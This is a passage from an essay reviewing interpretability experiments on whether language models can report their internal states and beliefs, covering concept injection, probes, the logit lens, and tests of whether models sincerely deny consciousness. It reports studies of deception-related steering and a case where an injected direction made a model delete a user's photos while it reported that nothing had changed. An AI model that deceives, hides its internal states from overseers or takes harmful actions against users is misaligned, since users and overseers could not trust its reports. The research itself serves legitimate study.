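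In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare the reportable directions to the *global workspace*, which in their theory of the human brain makes information available to many processes at once. They find several close similarities, discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests.

### From "bread" to a belief

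Even a model that passed all of these tests perfectly might be unable to report its beliefs. One reason is that a concept like "bread" isn't true or false, as a belief is. A researcher could inject the concept of Canberra into the Sydney model, and it might correctly say that it detects a thought about Canberra. She wouldn't learn from this which city the model takes to be the capital, since a person who believes that Sydney is the capital can also think about Canberra.

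Injected concepts are also anomalies, and Gemma's detection of them depends on this, because its evidence carriers respond when the injection disturbs the activations. If the Sydney model represents Canberra as the capital, that representation is an ordinary product of reading a question about Australia and presumably disturbs nothing. A model could therefore be excellent at detecting injected concepts and have no way of detecting the representations it forms in ordinary processing.

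A successful report is also a self-attribution, but one with unusually little commitment. The model reports detecting a thought about bread and often adds that the thought seems foreign. Moran's patient at least regards the belief that she was betrayed as her own, whereas the model is describing something it has just learned somebody else may have put there.

Some of the failures look more like avowals than the successes do. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected a concept strongly and Gemma said it saw the object, it was making a claim about the world, as people do when they express a belief. Injected objects also appeared in up to 87% of captions for real photographs that did not contain them. The models' answers to yes-or-no questions changed much less, so a model could claim in a caption that an object was present but not say so when asked directly. The model that said it had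 meant to say "bread" also took responsibility for the word, though wrongly. Researchers score such answers as errors because they are testing whether the model can identify an injection, but a test for avowal would measure whether planted states change what the model is prepared to assert.

We also can't conclude much from the roughly 80% of trials on which Opus 4.1 failed. The model was never exposed to injections in training, and a strength that works for one concept may be too weak for another or may garble the answer. Gemma often named the concept after someone answered "yes" on its behalf, and it detected far more injections once its refusals were removed. A denial under the standard prompt therefore doesn't show that a model would deny the injection under every prompt tried, let alone that it is unable to report it.

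### Injecting truth instead of bread

To get closer to belief, researchers could inject along the direction that a truth probe reads. The probe's total was w · x + b. If researchers add αw to the activations x, it becomes:

w · (x + αw) + b = (w · x + b) + α‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the invented example, the total was −2.9 for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and 2.2 for the same sentence about Canberra. Choosing α = 5.1/‖w‖² would raise the Sydney sentence to 2.2, and the probe's estimate that it is true from 0.05 to 0.90. Lowering the Canberra sentence works the same way with a negative α.

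This changes whether a particular statement registers as true, which is much more like changing a belief than adding "bread" is. It is also less anomalous, because the model reaches 2.2 by itself on other sentences. That value could still be unusual for this statement, so the experiment would need sham trials and injections of the same size in random directions.

Marks and Tegmark, among others, have altered truth representations to see whether a model's assertions change. The new step would be to ask the model about the representation as well. Suppose that lowering the truth representation of the Canberra sentence makes the Sydney model stop booking hotels in Canberra, while it still says that the capital is Sydney. If its reports about its own activations follow the change, the model is in the position of Moran's patient. If they don't, the representation affects its behaviour but not its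 assertions or self-reports, as we would expect of an unavailable belief.

Causal bypassing would be a problem here too. A model may treat even a question about its activations as transparent and answer it by thinking about Australia. An injection that changed its opinion would then change its self-report without the model detecting anything about itself. But this can't explain a self-report that changes while the assertion stays the same, so experiments should look for this result.

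Asking the model whether it detects an *injection* would be less useful. Macar and colleagues compared the concepts that Gemma usually detects with those it usually misses. They found that the direction separating the two groups is associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. An injection along a truth direction might shift the model towards one of these ends, making it more or less likely to report an injection for reasons unrelated to the statement.

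Lindsey suggests injecting representations of whole statements as a next step. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that is a step in that direction. The experiment gave models text that contradicted a fact they knew, for instance by favouring Rome over Paris as the capital of France, and had them estimate how strongly they represented each answer. Injecting a vector for the false answer raised the models' estimates for that answer and lowered those for the true one. Singh and colleagues object that the models may have worked out their estimates from the names of the two cities, so the injection could have disturbed that calculation without the models monitoring their own states. A vector for Rome also represents only the concept of the city, not the claim that Rome is the capital of France.

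## Signals present in the activations but missing from the answer

Gemma reported many more injected concepts after researchers removed the direction that produces its refusals, so its ordinary answers must have left out information in its activations. Two studies from 2026 looked for such omissions directly by measuring an internal signal and the model's answer on the same trials. Their results seem to conflict on whether the right question can get a model to report the information.

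### A "yes" that fades in the last layers

In the original protocol of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the injected vector is still acting on the model while it answers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed it before asking. They worked mainly with a 64-layer Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and a trial went like this:

1. The researchers wrote the start of a conversation in advance: a message about the experiment, and a reply from the model with nothing in it but a pair of brackets.
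2. While the model read this, they added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42. A model stores some intermediate results for each token so that later tokens can draw on them, and these stored results now carried traces of the concept.
3. They removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.
4. They began its reply with "The answer is" and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

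The text was the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the stored results.

To follow the signal through the network, they used a method called the *logit lens*. After its last layer, a model multiplies its activations by a large matrix U, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with the activations h at an earlier layer ℓ:

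probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(U · h_ℓ)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. The result shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Unlike a probe, the method needs no labelled examples, but it finds only information that already points towards some word.

The injection made little difference until about layer 48. After that, the probability of "yes" on injected trials climbed to nearly 100%, and the gap between injected and untouched trials was widest between layers 58 and 62. The probability then fell steeply in the last two or three layers. When the researchers asked the question without background information, the final probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without.

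Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the fading, none of which they tested: later training that discourages odd claims about oneself, the rarity of such claims in the original training text, or a cautious "no" to an unfamiliar question. The gates that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced in Gemma could produce this pattern. Removing Gemma's refusal direction did not eliminate that circuit, so refusals and the default "no" seem to be separate obstacles.

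Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found something similar in smaller models. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words and asked the model which word they had altered, with "none" as an option. A few attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, helped select the position. A separate group of 32 heads affected whether the model named any position. When the researchers reset these 32 heads to their values from a trial with no injection, the models answered "none" more often, even when the heads that select the position still carried the location. A model's activations can therefore contain the right answer to a question about its own state even when the model answers that nothing happened.

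### What a change of prompt can release

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the first message. It explained how information from earlier tokens can reach later ones and quoted an abstract reporting that some models can introspect. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% on trials with an injection but only to 0.8% on trials without an injection.

They tried 24 prompts and scored each by averaging the model's accuracy on injected and untouched trials, so guessing would score 50%. The plain question scored 50.1% alone and about 70% with the document. A version that falsely said the researchers had retrained the model's weights scored 84% with the same document, so the model evidently wasn't working out what they had done to it. A vaguer question, which asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", scored 68% alone and 84% after a passage of meaningless mock Latin.

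The document had the opposite effect on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose score fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because it now said "yes" on 97% of the untouched trials. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 88.6% with the document. A prompt that helps one model report its state can lead another to claim a state it isn't in.

With the plain question, injections shifted the Qwen model's answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, so they didn't simply make it agreeable. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on its reports of injected thoughts. But its answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts they shifted more than its answers about injected thoughts did. Part of the effect on those reports may therefore come from the model being unsure.

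The stored results also carried information about which concept had been injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used the logit lens to read the number it favoured at layer 62. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and with the best prompt the readings supplied 1.66 bits. The readings identified programming on 99.9% of its trials and death on 89%, but never cats or bread. A general signal that something was unusual couldn't have produced this pattern. But Lederman and Mahowald object that it may show only that the injected concept was still present, not that the model recognised it as something in its own state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

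### Eight models that answer no better than chance

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight openly available models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, whether anything had changed in their computation. The interventions included zeroing the activations at one layer and weakening a single attention head, so the models had no concept to name. Ferrara took the tasks from twelve standard tests and made over 78,000 measurements.

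Its main measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Take one real trial and one sham trial at random. The AUROC is the probability that the model's report gives a higher score to the real one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(real > sham) + ½ P(real = sham)

For example, a model might rate the chance of a change at 0.9 and 0.4 on two real trials, and at 0.6 and 0.4 on two sham trials. Pairing each real trial with each sham trial gives four pairs. The real trial has the higher rating in two pairs, the lower rating in one, and the same rating in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.625. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. A model that always gives the same answer also scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

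The sham trials are needed to interpret the models' reports. Mistral 7B said that something had changed on 94.9% of the real trials with a usable answer, but it also said so on 89.5% of the sham trials. Qwen2.5 7B never reported a change on either. Across the 11,216 pairs in the largest set of trials, which came from these two models, the AUROC was about 0.5007, and Ferrara calculates that any real advantage over chance was below 0.15 percentage points. The tiny observed advantage became a small disadvantage when Ferrara counted unscorable answers as reports of no change instead of leaving them out.

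The design had two further controls. The first was a random perturbation that disrupted the model's next-word probabilities as much as the real intervention did. If a model reports both equally often, it is detecting disruption in general. The second was an observer, an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the visible text. If the model's self-reports are no more accurate than the observer's guesses, they give no evidence of privileged access.

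Ferrara only partly implemented these controls. The matching worked for Qwen2.5 7B, but for Mistral the random perturbation was about 40% too disruptive. For the other six models, Ferrara used a standard perturbation size without matching its effect. Ferrara had planned to use the best of three observers, including a stronger model and a trained classifier, but the reported comparisons used only the weakest, another copy of the same model. In the main runs, this observer saw only the task, because the question was asked before the model had written anything.

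These gaps barely weaken the negative result, since the models had already failed to tell real trials from sham ones. They matter more for a secondary finding, that most of the models reported a change more often after the random perturbation than after the real intervention. Phi-4, for example, reported a change on 58.0% of trials with the random perturbation and 29.5% of trials with the real intervention. Its random perturbation wasn't matched to the real intervention for effect, so it may just have been more disruptive.

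The activations nonetheless contained the information. Probes trained at the altered layer recognised an intervention with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B and 75.0% in Mistral. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. Probes at later layers made no errors on 48 test examples. After Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to report one kind of intervention, the model was right on all 100 real trials and all 100 sham trials, with perturbations that were not in its training data. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the report.

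That conclusion depends on how much we can infer from a successful probe. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues altered the activations of one of nine sentences and tested whether a probe and the model could each identify it. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of the model's basic training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

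The probe already scored 37.2% on the untrained network, whose weights were random. Such a network has no beliefs or anything else to report. A strong intervention leaves a trace that a probe can detect simply because of how these networks pass information along, so the trace is weak evidence of a state that the model itself could use.

### Is it the model or the method?

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found almost nothing in the answer when they asked the plain question. They then showed that other questions worked, whereas Ferrara's model-wide result is for immediate questions about whether the computation had changed.

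Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B, one of Ferrara's eight models, does much better on other tests. Zou and colleagues found that it located injected concepts on 44.3% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions, though they had first selected the 300 concepts that worked best. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disrupted the activations for one of two sentences, either by adding meaningless noise or by randomly switching parts of them off. All eight of their models, including the same Llama, identified the disrupted sentence with about 80% accuracy or more.

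A model that must pick which of two sentences was perturbed cannot answer that neither was. When Fornasiere and colleagues instead showed the models a single sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed, most said "yes" more often as the perturbation grew. OLMo 3.1 32B rarely did, although it had picked the perturbed sentence from a pair more than 95% of the time. Training on preferred answers had made it more reluctant to say "yes" without making it less sensitive to the perturbation.

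A speaker who always says "no" may therefore have a high threshold for saying "yes", as in one reading of Gur and Sackeim's voice experiments, and needn't lack access to anything.

Yes-or-no questions can also make a model seem to detect a signal when it doesn't. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to say that it detected a thought, but also raised its tendency to say that humans can breathe underwater by the same amount. After subtracting that general shift, no evidence of detection remained.

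The result also depends on which layer is altered. In Rubin and colleagues' test, OLMo's accuracy was 89.6% when they altered the first layer and 37.7% when they altered the seventh at the same relative strength. Ferrara altered a single layer in the main runs, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues altered 22. A negative result at one layer, with one wording, is weak evidence of what the model could report under other conditions.

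Ferrara's interventions may have been too meaningless to report, since random vectors didn't work for Pearson-Vogel and colleagues either. Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested this possibility with a direction that other researchers had derived from descriptions of pain, in models that included a 32-billion-parameter Qwen from the same family. Ferrara applied the direction while the model read a task and wrote its answer, then removed it and asked in a new turn what had changed. The Qwen model never named pain in 2,880 trials, including those with a version trained not to deny having feelings, although a probe could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly.

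So neither size nor a lack of meaning fully explains the conflict. But Ferrara's three main questions were short, and none came with a document about how introspection might work. Pain may also be harder to report than programming, as cats and bread were. The obvious next experiment would combine Ferrara's pain direction with Pearson-Vogel's prompts. Until someone runs it, differences in method seem to explain most of the conflict, although the Llama 70B results show that which method works depends on the model.

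The signals are also "missing" in different senses across the studies. In the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested, an inclination to say "yes" appeared and then faded, which looks like a suppressed answer. In the pain study, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B could still identify the injected state at the last layer with 99.5% accuracy, but the logit lens showed no movement towards the answer "pain". The ocean direction, by contrast, made its own answer about nine times as likely, although the model's altered text may have helped. A probe can read the pain pattern, but the pattern doesn't seem to point towards any word, so there may never have been an answer to suppress.

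### How far this is from a hidden belief

Both lines of work show that a model can contain information about its own state that its answer leaves out, but this information is about an intervention. Finding with a probe that someone zeroed the activations at layer 16 doesn't show that the model has registered any statement about Australia as true or false. Even injecting "truth", one of Pearson-Vogel's nine concepts, doesn't make the model register any particular statement as true.

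The Qwen model's signal was also not inaccessible in the strongest sense, because it appeared in the model's answers to other prompts. Under the plain question, it reached only the second grade of unavailability, in which the model denies it when asked.

The 39.9% is also an average over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. The model may say "yes" about four times in ten whatever the concept, or it may nearly always report some concepts and almost never report others. In the second case, some injections would still count as unreported under that prompt.

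It is unclear whether the prompts removed an active block of the kind Stich had in mind. The document gives the model some reason to stop denying that it can introspect, so its effect on the plain question fits the removal of a block. But the figure for the vague question rose from 68% to 84% with filler text, which gives no such reason. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the vague wording may avoid triggering trained denials. The vague question may also be easier, because a model could answer it from the lingering effect of the concept without representing anything about its own state.

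The pain direction comes closer to the evidence the avowal-gap account requires, because it changed behaviour other than reporting. Ferrara gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a choice between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp. The model never deleted the photographs without an injection, but it did so on 80.2% of trials when the pain direction was injected, compared with 29.2% for sadness and 22.5% for a random direction. In a related task, the model named pain in none of 1,212 reports, including 373 that followed a harmful choice.

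It isn't clear that the model was in pain without knowing it, because "pain" may be the wrong name for the state. When Ferrara applied the direction to Llama while it completed sentences about how it felt, Llama wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and no words for physical pain. A model feeling something like self-reproach would be right not to choose "pain" from a list. The Qwen model was still wrong to answer that nothing had changed. Whatever the state was, it had no content that could be true or false, so it couldn't be a belief that contradicted the model's answer.

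Ferrara also left the pain direction on while asking the question. At roughly the strength used in the original work on that direction, models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, a smaller Qwen model wrote that it was "so damned worthless". That looks much more like an avowal than a tick beside "pain", but the same model produced similar complaints when Ferrara asked it to judge the tone of a neutral passage about a kitchen table, so the injection was affecting whatever it wrote.

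An unaltered model often detected pain or sadness in the altered models' answers. Similarly, Ann's sister might notice gloom in Ann's voice, which would be evidence about Ann but not an avowal by her.

To test for hidden belief, researchers could ask the Sydney model an ordinary question, such as what the capital of Australia is, and take the same measurements with the logit lens. If the probability of "Canberra" rose to nearly 100% at layer 60 and "Sydney" then replaced it, this would suggest a hidden belief more strongly than a probe's output would, because "Canberra" would look like an answer that the last layers had blocked. But "Canberra" could also be one of several candidates that the model was still comparing, so the researchers would still need to remove the supposed block and check the hotel bookings.

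### A doubtful "no"

Ferrara's first study had one exception to its negative result. In all 94 real and 96 sham trials with usable answers, Qwen2.5 7B answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 0.620 on the real trials and 0.858 on the sham ones. This confidence separated real from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.5 for the answer alone.

The effect is modest, and it is the largest of eight that Ferrara examined without correcting for multiple comparisons. It also may not be specific to this intervention, since disrupting a model's computation could make it less sure of everything, including that humans can't breathe underwater. Asking the model how confident it is in unrelated answers on the same trials would help settle this.

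Even so, the model's confidence ratings complicate what counts as its answer. Confidence of 0.858 that nothing happened implies a 14% chance that something did, and confidence of 0.620 implies 38%. The self-report therefore carries some information about the model's state, which makes the state slightly reportable. But the model hasn't avowed that anything changed, since both times it asserted that nothing had and rated that as more likely than not. Ann's lack of conviction likewise gives her sister a reason to suspect a hidden belief, but doesn't express one.

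It is unclear what a model's stated confidence measures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that it reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, not just the probabilities of the words in the answer. That is a reason to treat it as a report in its own right. But if the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) is right, Qwen's 0.620 may reflect how committed it was to "no" more than how likely it judged a change to be.

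*Don't Ask* (2026) reads a model's ratings of its own state from the probabilities of all the digits it might have written, instead of the one it wrote. This may be more sensitive, just as the probability of "yes" is a more sensitive measure than the word the model produces. But the model hasn't said a digit that it only might have written. If every such probability counted as an avowal, hardly any state that affects the output would be unavailable to self-report, whereas almost any reluctance to say "yes" would look like an unconscious state if only the most likely word counted.

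A sensible rule is to count as self-report what the model asserts, including any confidence it states, and to treat unstated probabilities as evidence about its state, like a probe's output. Suppose the Sydney model says that Australia's capital is Sydney with a confidence of 0.55, but gives 0.99 for its answers about other countries' capitals. It has expressed doubt, but could still have a hidden belief that the capital is Canberra. If it says "Sydney" with a stated confidence of 0.10, it has told the user that the capital is probably some other city, so at least its disbelief in its own answer is not hidden.

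## Experiments on models' reports of their own beliefs

A few experiments study something closer to belief than experiments that inject concepts or random noise into a model. In some, researchers ask a model how strongly it represents each of two rival answers to a factual question. In others, they test whether a model is sincere when it denies being conscious.

### Paris against New York

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models a question together with a false answer, such as "The capital of France is New York. What is the capital of France?" As the model reasoned in writing before giving its final answer, the researchers measured how strongly it represented Paris and New York.

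The experiments tested one item on a list of possible signs of consciousness in AI, which requires a system to act on its beliefs and to update them by monitoring its own processing. A "belief" here is a representation of a concept that arises in response to the input and guides the model's output, even if the model doesn't hold it true. In this sense the model has a Paris belief and a New York belief, which compete to determine its answer.

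To calculate their measure, *Belief Dominance*, they take the activations at one token and one layer of the reasoning and paste them into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model goes on to mention Paris, those activations score 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. (They paste the activations in at several layers and count a mention in any of the resulting texts.) The Belief Dominance of an answer b over a piece of reasoning g is the average score:

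BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) · Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b)

Here |g| is the number of tokens in the reasoning, L is the number of layers, hᵢₗ stands for the activations at token i and layer l, and ψ is the score, which is either 0 or 1.

In an invented example, suppose the reasoning is 10 tokens long and the researchers use 20 layers, which gives 200 sets of activations. If 50 of them make the model mention Paris and 90 make it mention New York, Paris scores 0.25 and New York scores 0.45. The difference, 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20, is negative, so New York dominated.

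With no false claim in the prompt, the median difference in favour of the true answer was 0.45 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.61 in Llama 3.3 70B. Asserting the false answer lowered it to −0.35 in Gemma and 0.21 in Llama. Mentioning the false answer without claiming it was correct ("New York is a city") had a much smaller effect. A false claim from Encyclopaedia Britannica had a larger effect than one from an anonymous Reddit post.

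The researchers then added activations that encoded the answer the model had not chosen. On the factual questions, this moved the final scores towards that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, where chance would be 50%. Scores can move without the answer changing, but a slightly stronger injection did change the answer in 28% of cases, compared with 4.6% for random noise and 6.5% for unrelated activations. Even when the researchers made the model repeat its original reasoning word for word, 19% of the answers changed.

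So these representations guide the model's answers, but that doesn't make them beliefs like Ann's. A model that writes "the user says New York, but I know it's Paris" will represent New York strongly while rejecting it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept this, and say a high score for Paris shows that the model encodes Paris, not that it endorses Paris as the answer. In 64% of the cases where models stuck to the true answer, the false one was strongly represented during their reasoning but did not show up in the final scores. This is hardly a hidden belief, since anyone who argues against a claim has to think about it.

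The avowal-gap account requires the opposite pattern, in which a model answers "New York" while its representation of "Paris" remains strong. This seems to be uncommon. Models mostly gave the false answer when its representation was dominant and the representation of the true answer had nearly disappeared. When instructed to treat the user as absolutely authoritative, Llama gave false answers with more of the true answer's representation still present, but an answer given under that instruction isn't sincere.

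Belief Dominance also detects only what the model can put into words when researchers paste its activations into another sentence, so it would miss a belief that the model could never express. This is less of a drawback for the avowal-gap account than it sounds, because the Sydney model could describe Canberra fluently under this procedure and still be unable to say that Canberra is the capital.

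### Can a model report its own score?

To find out whether models have access to these scores, the researchers adapted a design from *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). The design imitates neurofeedback, in which people see a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to regulate it. The model gets a prompt full of example sentences, each followed by a label that the experimenters calculated from the model's activations, and has to predict the label for a new sentence.

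Li, Xiong and colleagues calculated the labels in two ways. They trained a probe to distinguish ethical from unethical conduct in short descriptions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her, and split its outputs into two groups. They also found the directions along which the activations varied most, known as principal components, and grouped the sentences by their position along one of them. The models predicted both kinds of label well above chance, which the researchers took as evidence that models can monitor their activations.

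Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues labelled questions by Belief Dominance, with 1 for low, 2 for middling and 3 for high. They showed each model 30 labelled questions and told it only that the label scored "the activation of your brain". Gemma and Llama then labelled new questions correctly 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers injected activations for the false answer, Gemma rated that answer "high" on 47% of questions, up from 17%. Injecting activations for an unrelated concept hardly changed the ratings.

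### What two names give away

Singh and colleagues object that a model could predict such labels without any access to its activations. Part of their evidence is that accuracy dropped when they scrambled the ethics labels before training the probe. The new probe therefore still measured a real direction in the activations, which a model with access to them could have learned to report, but that direction no longer corresponded to anything in the text.

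For Belief Dominance, they trained simple classifiers on only the *embeddings* of two names, for instance "France" and "Rome", with Rome as the false answer. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that stand for words before the first layer has processed them. The classifiers received no question, false claim or reasoning. The table gives the percentage of labels that each method predicted correctly.

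| Method | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Classifier on subject and false answer | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Classifier on true and false answers | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |

The classifiers did at least as well as the models in every comparison. On a test set with equal numbers of each label, Llama's score fell from 54% to 39%, while the classifiers scored 51% and 54%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on something as simple as how common a name is, since familiar facts are harder to change in a model.

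The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30. But Singh and colleagues only needed to show that the names contain enough information to explain the models' modest success, and they did. Their result doesn't show that the models used the names, or that no version of the test could work.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* raises a related objection to a second claim by Li, Xiong and colleagues, that models can *control* their activations when asked. Anyone who read the prompt could work out the target, so a model might hit it just by writing a suitable sentence. The paper redesigns the task so that the prompt no longer reveals the target.

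Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues don't answer Singh and colleagues by name, but they report some relevant tests. Accuracy fell only from 47% to 45% when the new questions framed the false claim in a way none of the examples had. This shows that the models weren't relying on the framing, but Singh and colleagues' objection was about the names.

Another test answers the objection better. On 356 questions where Llama's scores and Gemma's differed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. The names were the same for both models, so how common a name is in general can't explain the advantage. But each model learned its own embeddings from its own training text, and these may reflect how familiar a name is to that model. A fairer comparison would again use two nearly identical models.

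Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that the injected content may have influenced the label through ordinary processing, without the model representing anything about its own state.

They also report that models seem to respond to conflict between the two answers. When told to trust the user in a conflict, Llama adopted the user's false answer in 39% of the cases with the least internal conflict and 53% of those with the most. When told to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the false answer in 11% of the cases with the least conflict and 7% of those with the most. They suggest that Llama tracks the conflict and uses it to decide when to apply the instruction. A simpler explanation seems to be that an instruction has more influence when the two answers are evenly matched.

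Even a model that scored perfectly on the labelling task would be only a little closer to avowing its beliefs. A model that answers "3" needn't know that the number concerns New York or that 3 means high, whereas Moran's patient can at least say what she believes.

### Does the model mean it?

None of these experiments tested sincerity, which an avowal also requires. Statements about consciousness are an obvious test case. Developers have trained many models to deny being conscious, so a denial could be sincere or only a trained reply.

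Kaiser and Enderby asked open models from three families 51 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" They asked the same questions about humans and about language models in general, along with a negated version of each. They then compared the probability of the answer "Yes" with the output of classifiers trained to predict from the models' activations whether "Yes" was the true answer.

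A classifier trained only on ordinary questions might just learn to predict the model's next word. To prevent this, Kaiser and Enderby also trained theirs on cases where the model's answer differs from the truth. They instructed models to answer "Yes" or "No" to everything, and included the questions about dangerous knowledge that models have reason to deny having.

| Model | Humans: answer | Humans: classifier | Itself: answer | Itself: classifier |
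|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The models attributed consciousness to humans and denied it of themselves, and the classifier's output matched their answers. When Kaiser and Enderby forced Qwen to answer "Yes" about itself, the average output stayed below 0.25. The output can contradict a denial, since it was close to 1 when Qwen denied having knowledge about fraud or hacking. Kaiser and Enderby conclude that the models are sincere when they deny being sentient.

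These figures come from the simplest of their three classifiers. The other two gave less tidy results, and rated both some statements about Qwen's sentience and their negations as probably false. But they also tended to follow whatever answer Qwen was forced to give. One classifier's score rose from about 0.15 to 0.79 when Qwen had to say "Yes", so Kaiser and Enderby had good reason to trust it less.

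Such a classifier can miss what a belief is about. Llama gave "Yes" a probability of 0.58 on questions about whether it had senses such as hearing and touch, and the classifier's average was 0.54. The written reasoning of other models in the study suggests an explanation for this odd result. Qwen, for example, took "you can hear rhythm in music" to be about the user. If Llama did the same, the classifier may have been right that Llama took the answer to be yes, but the belief, if there was one, wasn't about Llama.

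### Turning deception down

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, came to nearly the opposite view. They told models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Seven commercial models described one in 66% to 100% of trials. After writing about the Roman Empire instead, six of the seven never did. (Claude 4 Opus did so 82% of the time.)

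To test whether such claims were role-play, Berg and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder* on Llama 3.3 70B. This is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature according to the text that activates it. Berg and colleagues picked features with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty", and suppressed or amplified several at a time after the "focus" prompt. They then asked the model, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?", and told it to answer honestly.

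Llama said yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of 50 with them amplified. If the claims of experience were role-play, amplifying role-play should have produced more of them. Berg and colleagues infer that models may be role-playing when they deny experience. They also applied the steering to TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. They take this as a sign that the features relate to honesty in general.

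But TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, and someone who repeats a popular misconception usually isn't lying. The comparison is also between two kinds of steering, so much of the gap could come from amplification making the answers worse.

Other research gives reasons for caution about the method. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) reviews recent criticism of sparse autoencoders, including evidence that steering's effects depend heavily on layer, strength and context, and that random features can do about as well as trained ones on standard tests. Steering against deception also doesn't always reduce it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered a model against a direction derived from responses in which it had deceived without being told to. The average fabrication rating fell from 6.2 to 2.3 at a low strength, but at twice that strength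 it rose to 20.4, well above the range for random directions, though the responses were still coherent.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the steering may have changed what Llama believes rather than how honest it is. Llama would then have been sincere both when it denied being conscious and when it claimed to be. They propose testing this by combining the steering with their classifiers.

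One of Berg and colleagues' own results counts against reading the denials as role-play. Without the "focus" prompt, Llama never claimed to have experiences, however they steered it. They use this to argue that suppression doesn't simply remove Llama's training to deny consciousness. But if Llama had a standing belief that it was conscious and was lying about it, suppressing deception should have made it report that belief after any prompt. They could reply that the experience, and the belief in it, exist only while Llama is focusing on its own focus. Then its denials after other prompts would be honest, and the near-identical disclaimers that models gave after those prompts would no longer be evidence of role-play.

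The suggestibility that Lederman and Mahowald found in steered models may also contribute, but it wouldn't by itself explain why amplifying the features had the opposite effect, or why steering had no effect after the other prompts.

Kaiser and Enderby also tried a prompt like Berg's, without steering. Llama's average probability of answering "Yes" about itself rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the classifier's output rose only from 0.20 to 0.22. Taken at face value, this means the *claims* of experience were the insincere ones. But the same prompt lowered Llama's probability that humans are conscious from 0.96 to 0.62. After the prompt, the classifier also gave low ratings both to statements that Llama was conscious (0.22) and to their negations (0.07). These ratings violate Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition badly enough that we shouldn't treat the classifier's output as a belief.

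### One probe, two jobs

Kaiser and Enderby use their classifier to measure what a model believes, and count a statement as truthful if it agrees with the classifier. This is a sensible way to look for lies, but it can't detect self-deception.

Let q be the probe's estimate that p is true, and suppose the model states p. If the same probe measures both belief and sincerity, then:

- the model believes not-p if q is below 0.5;
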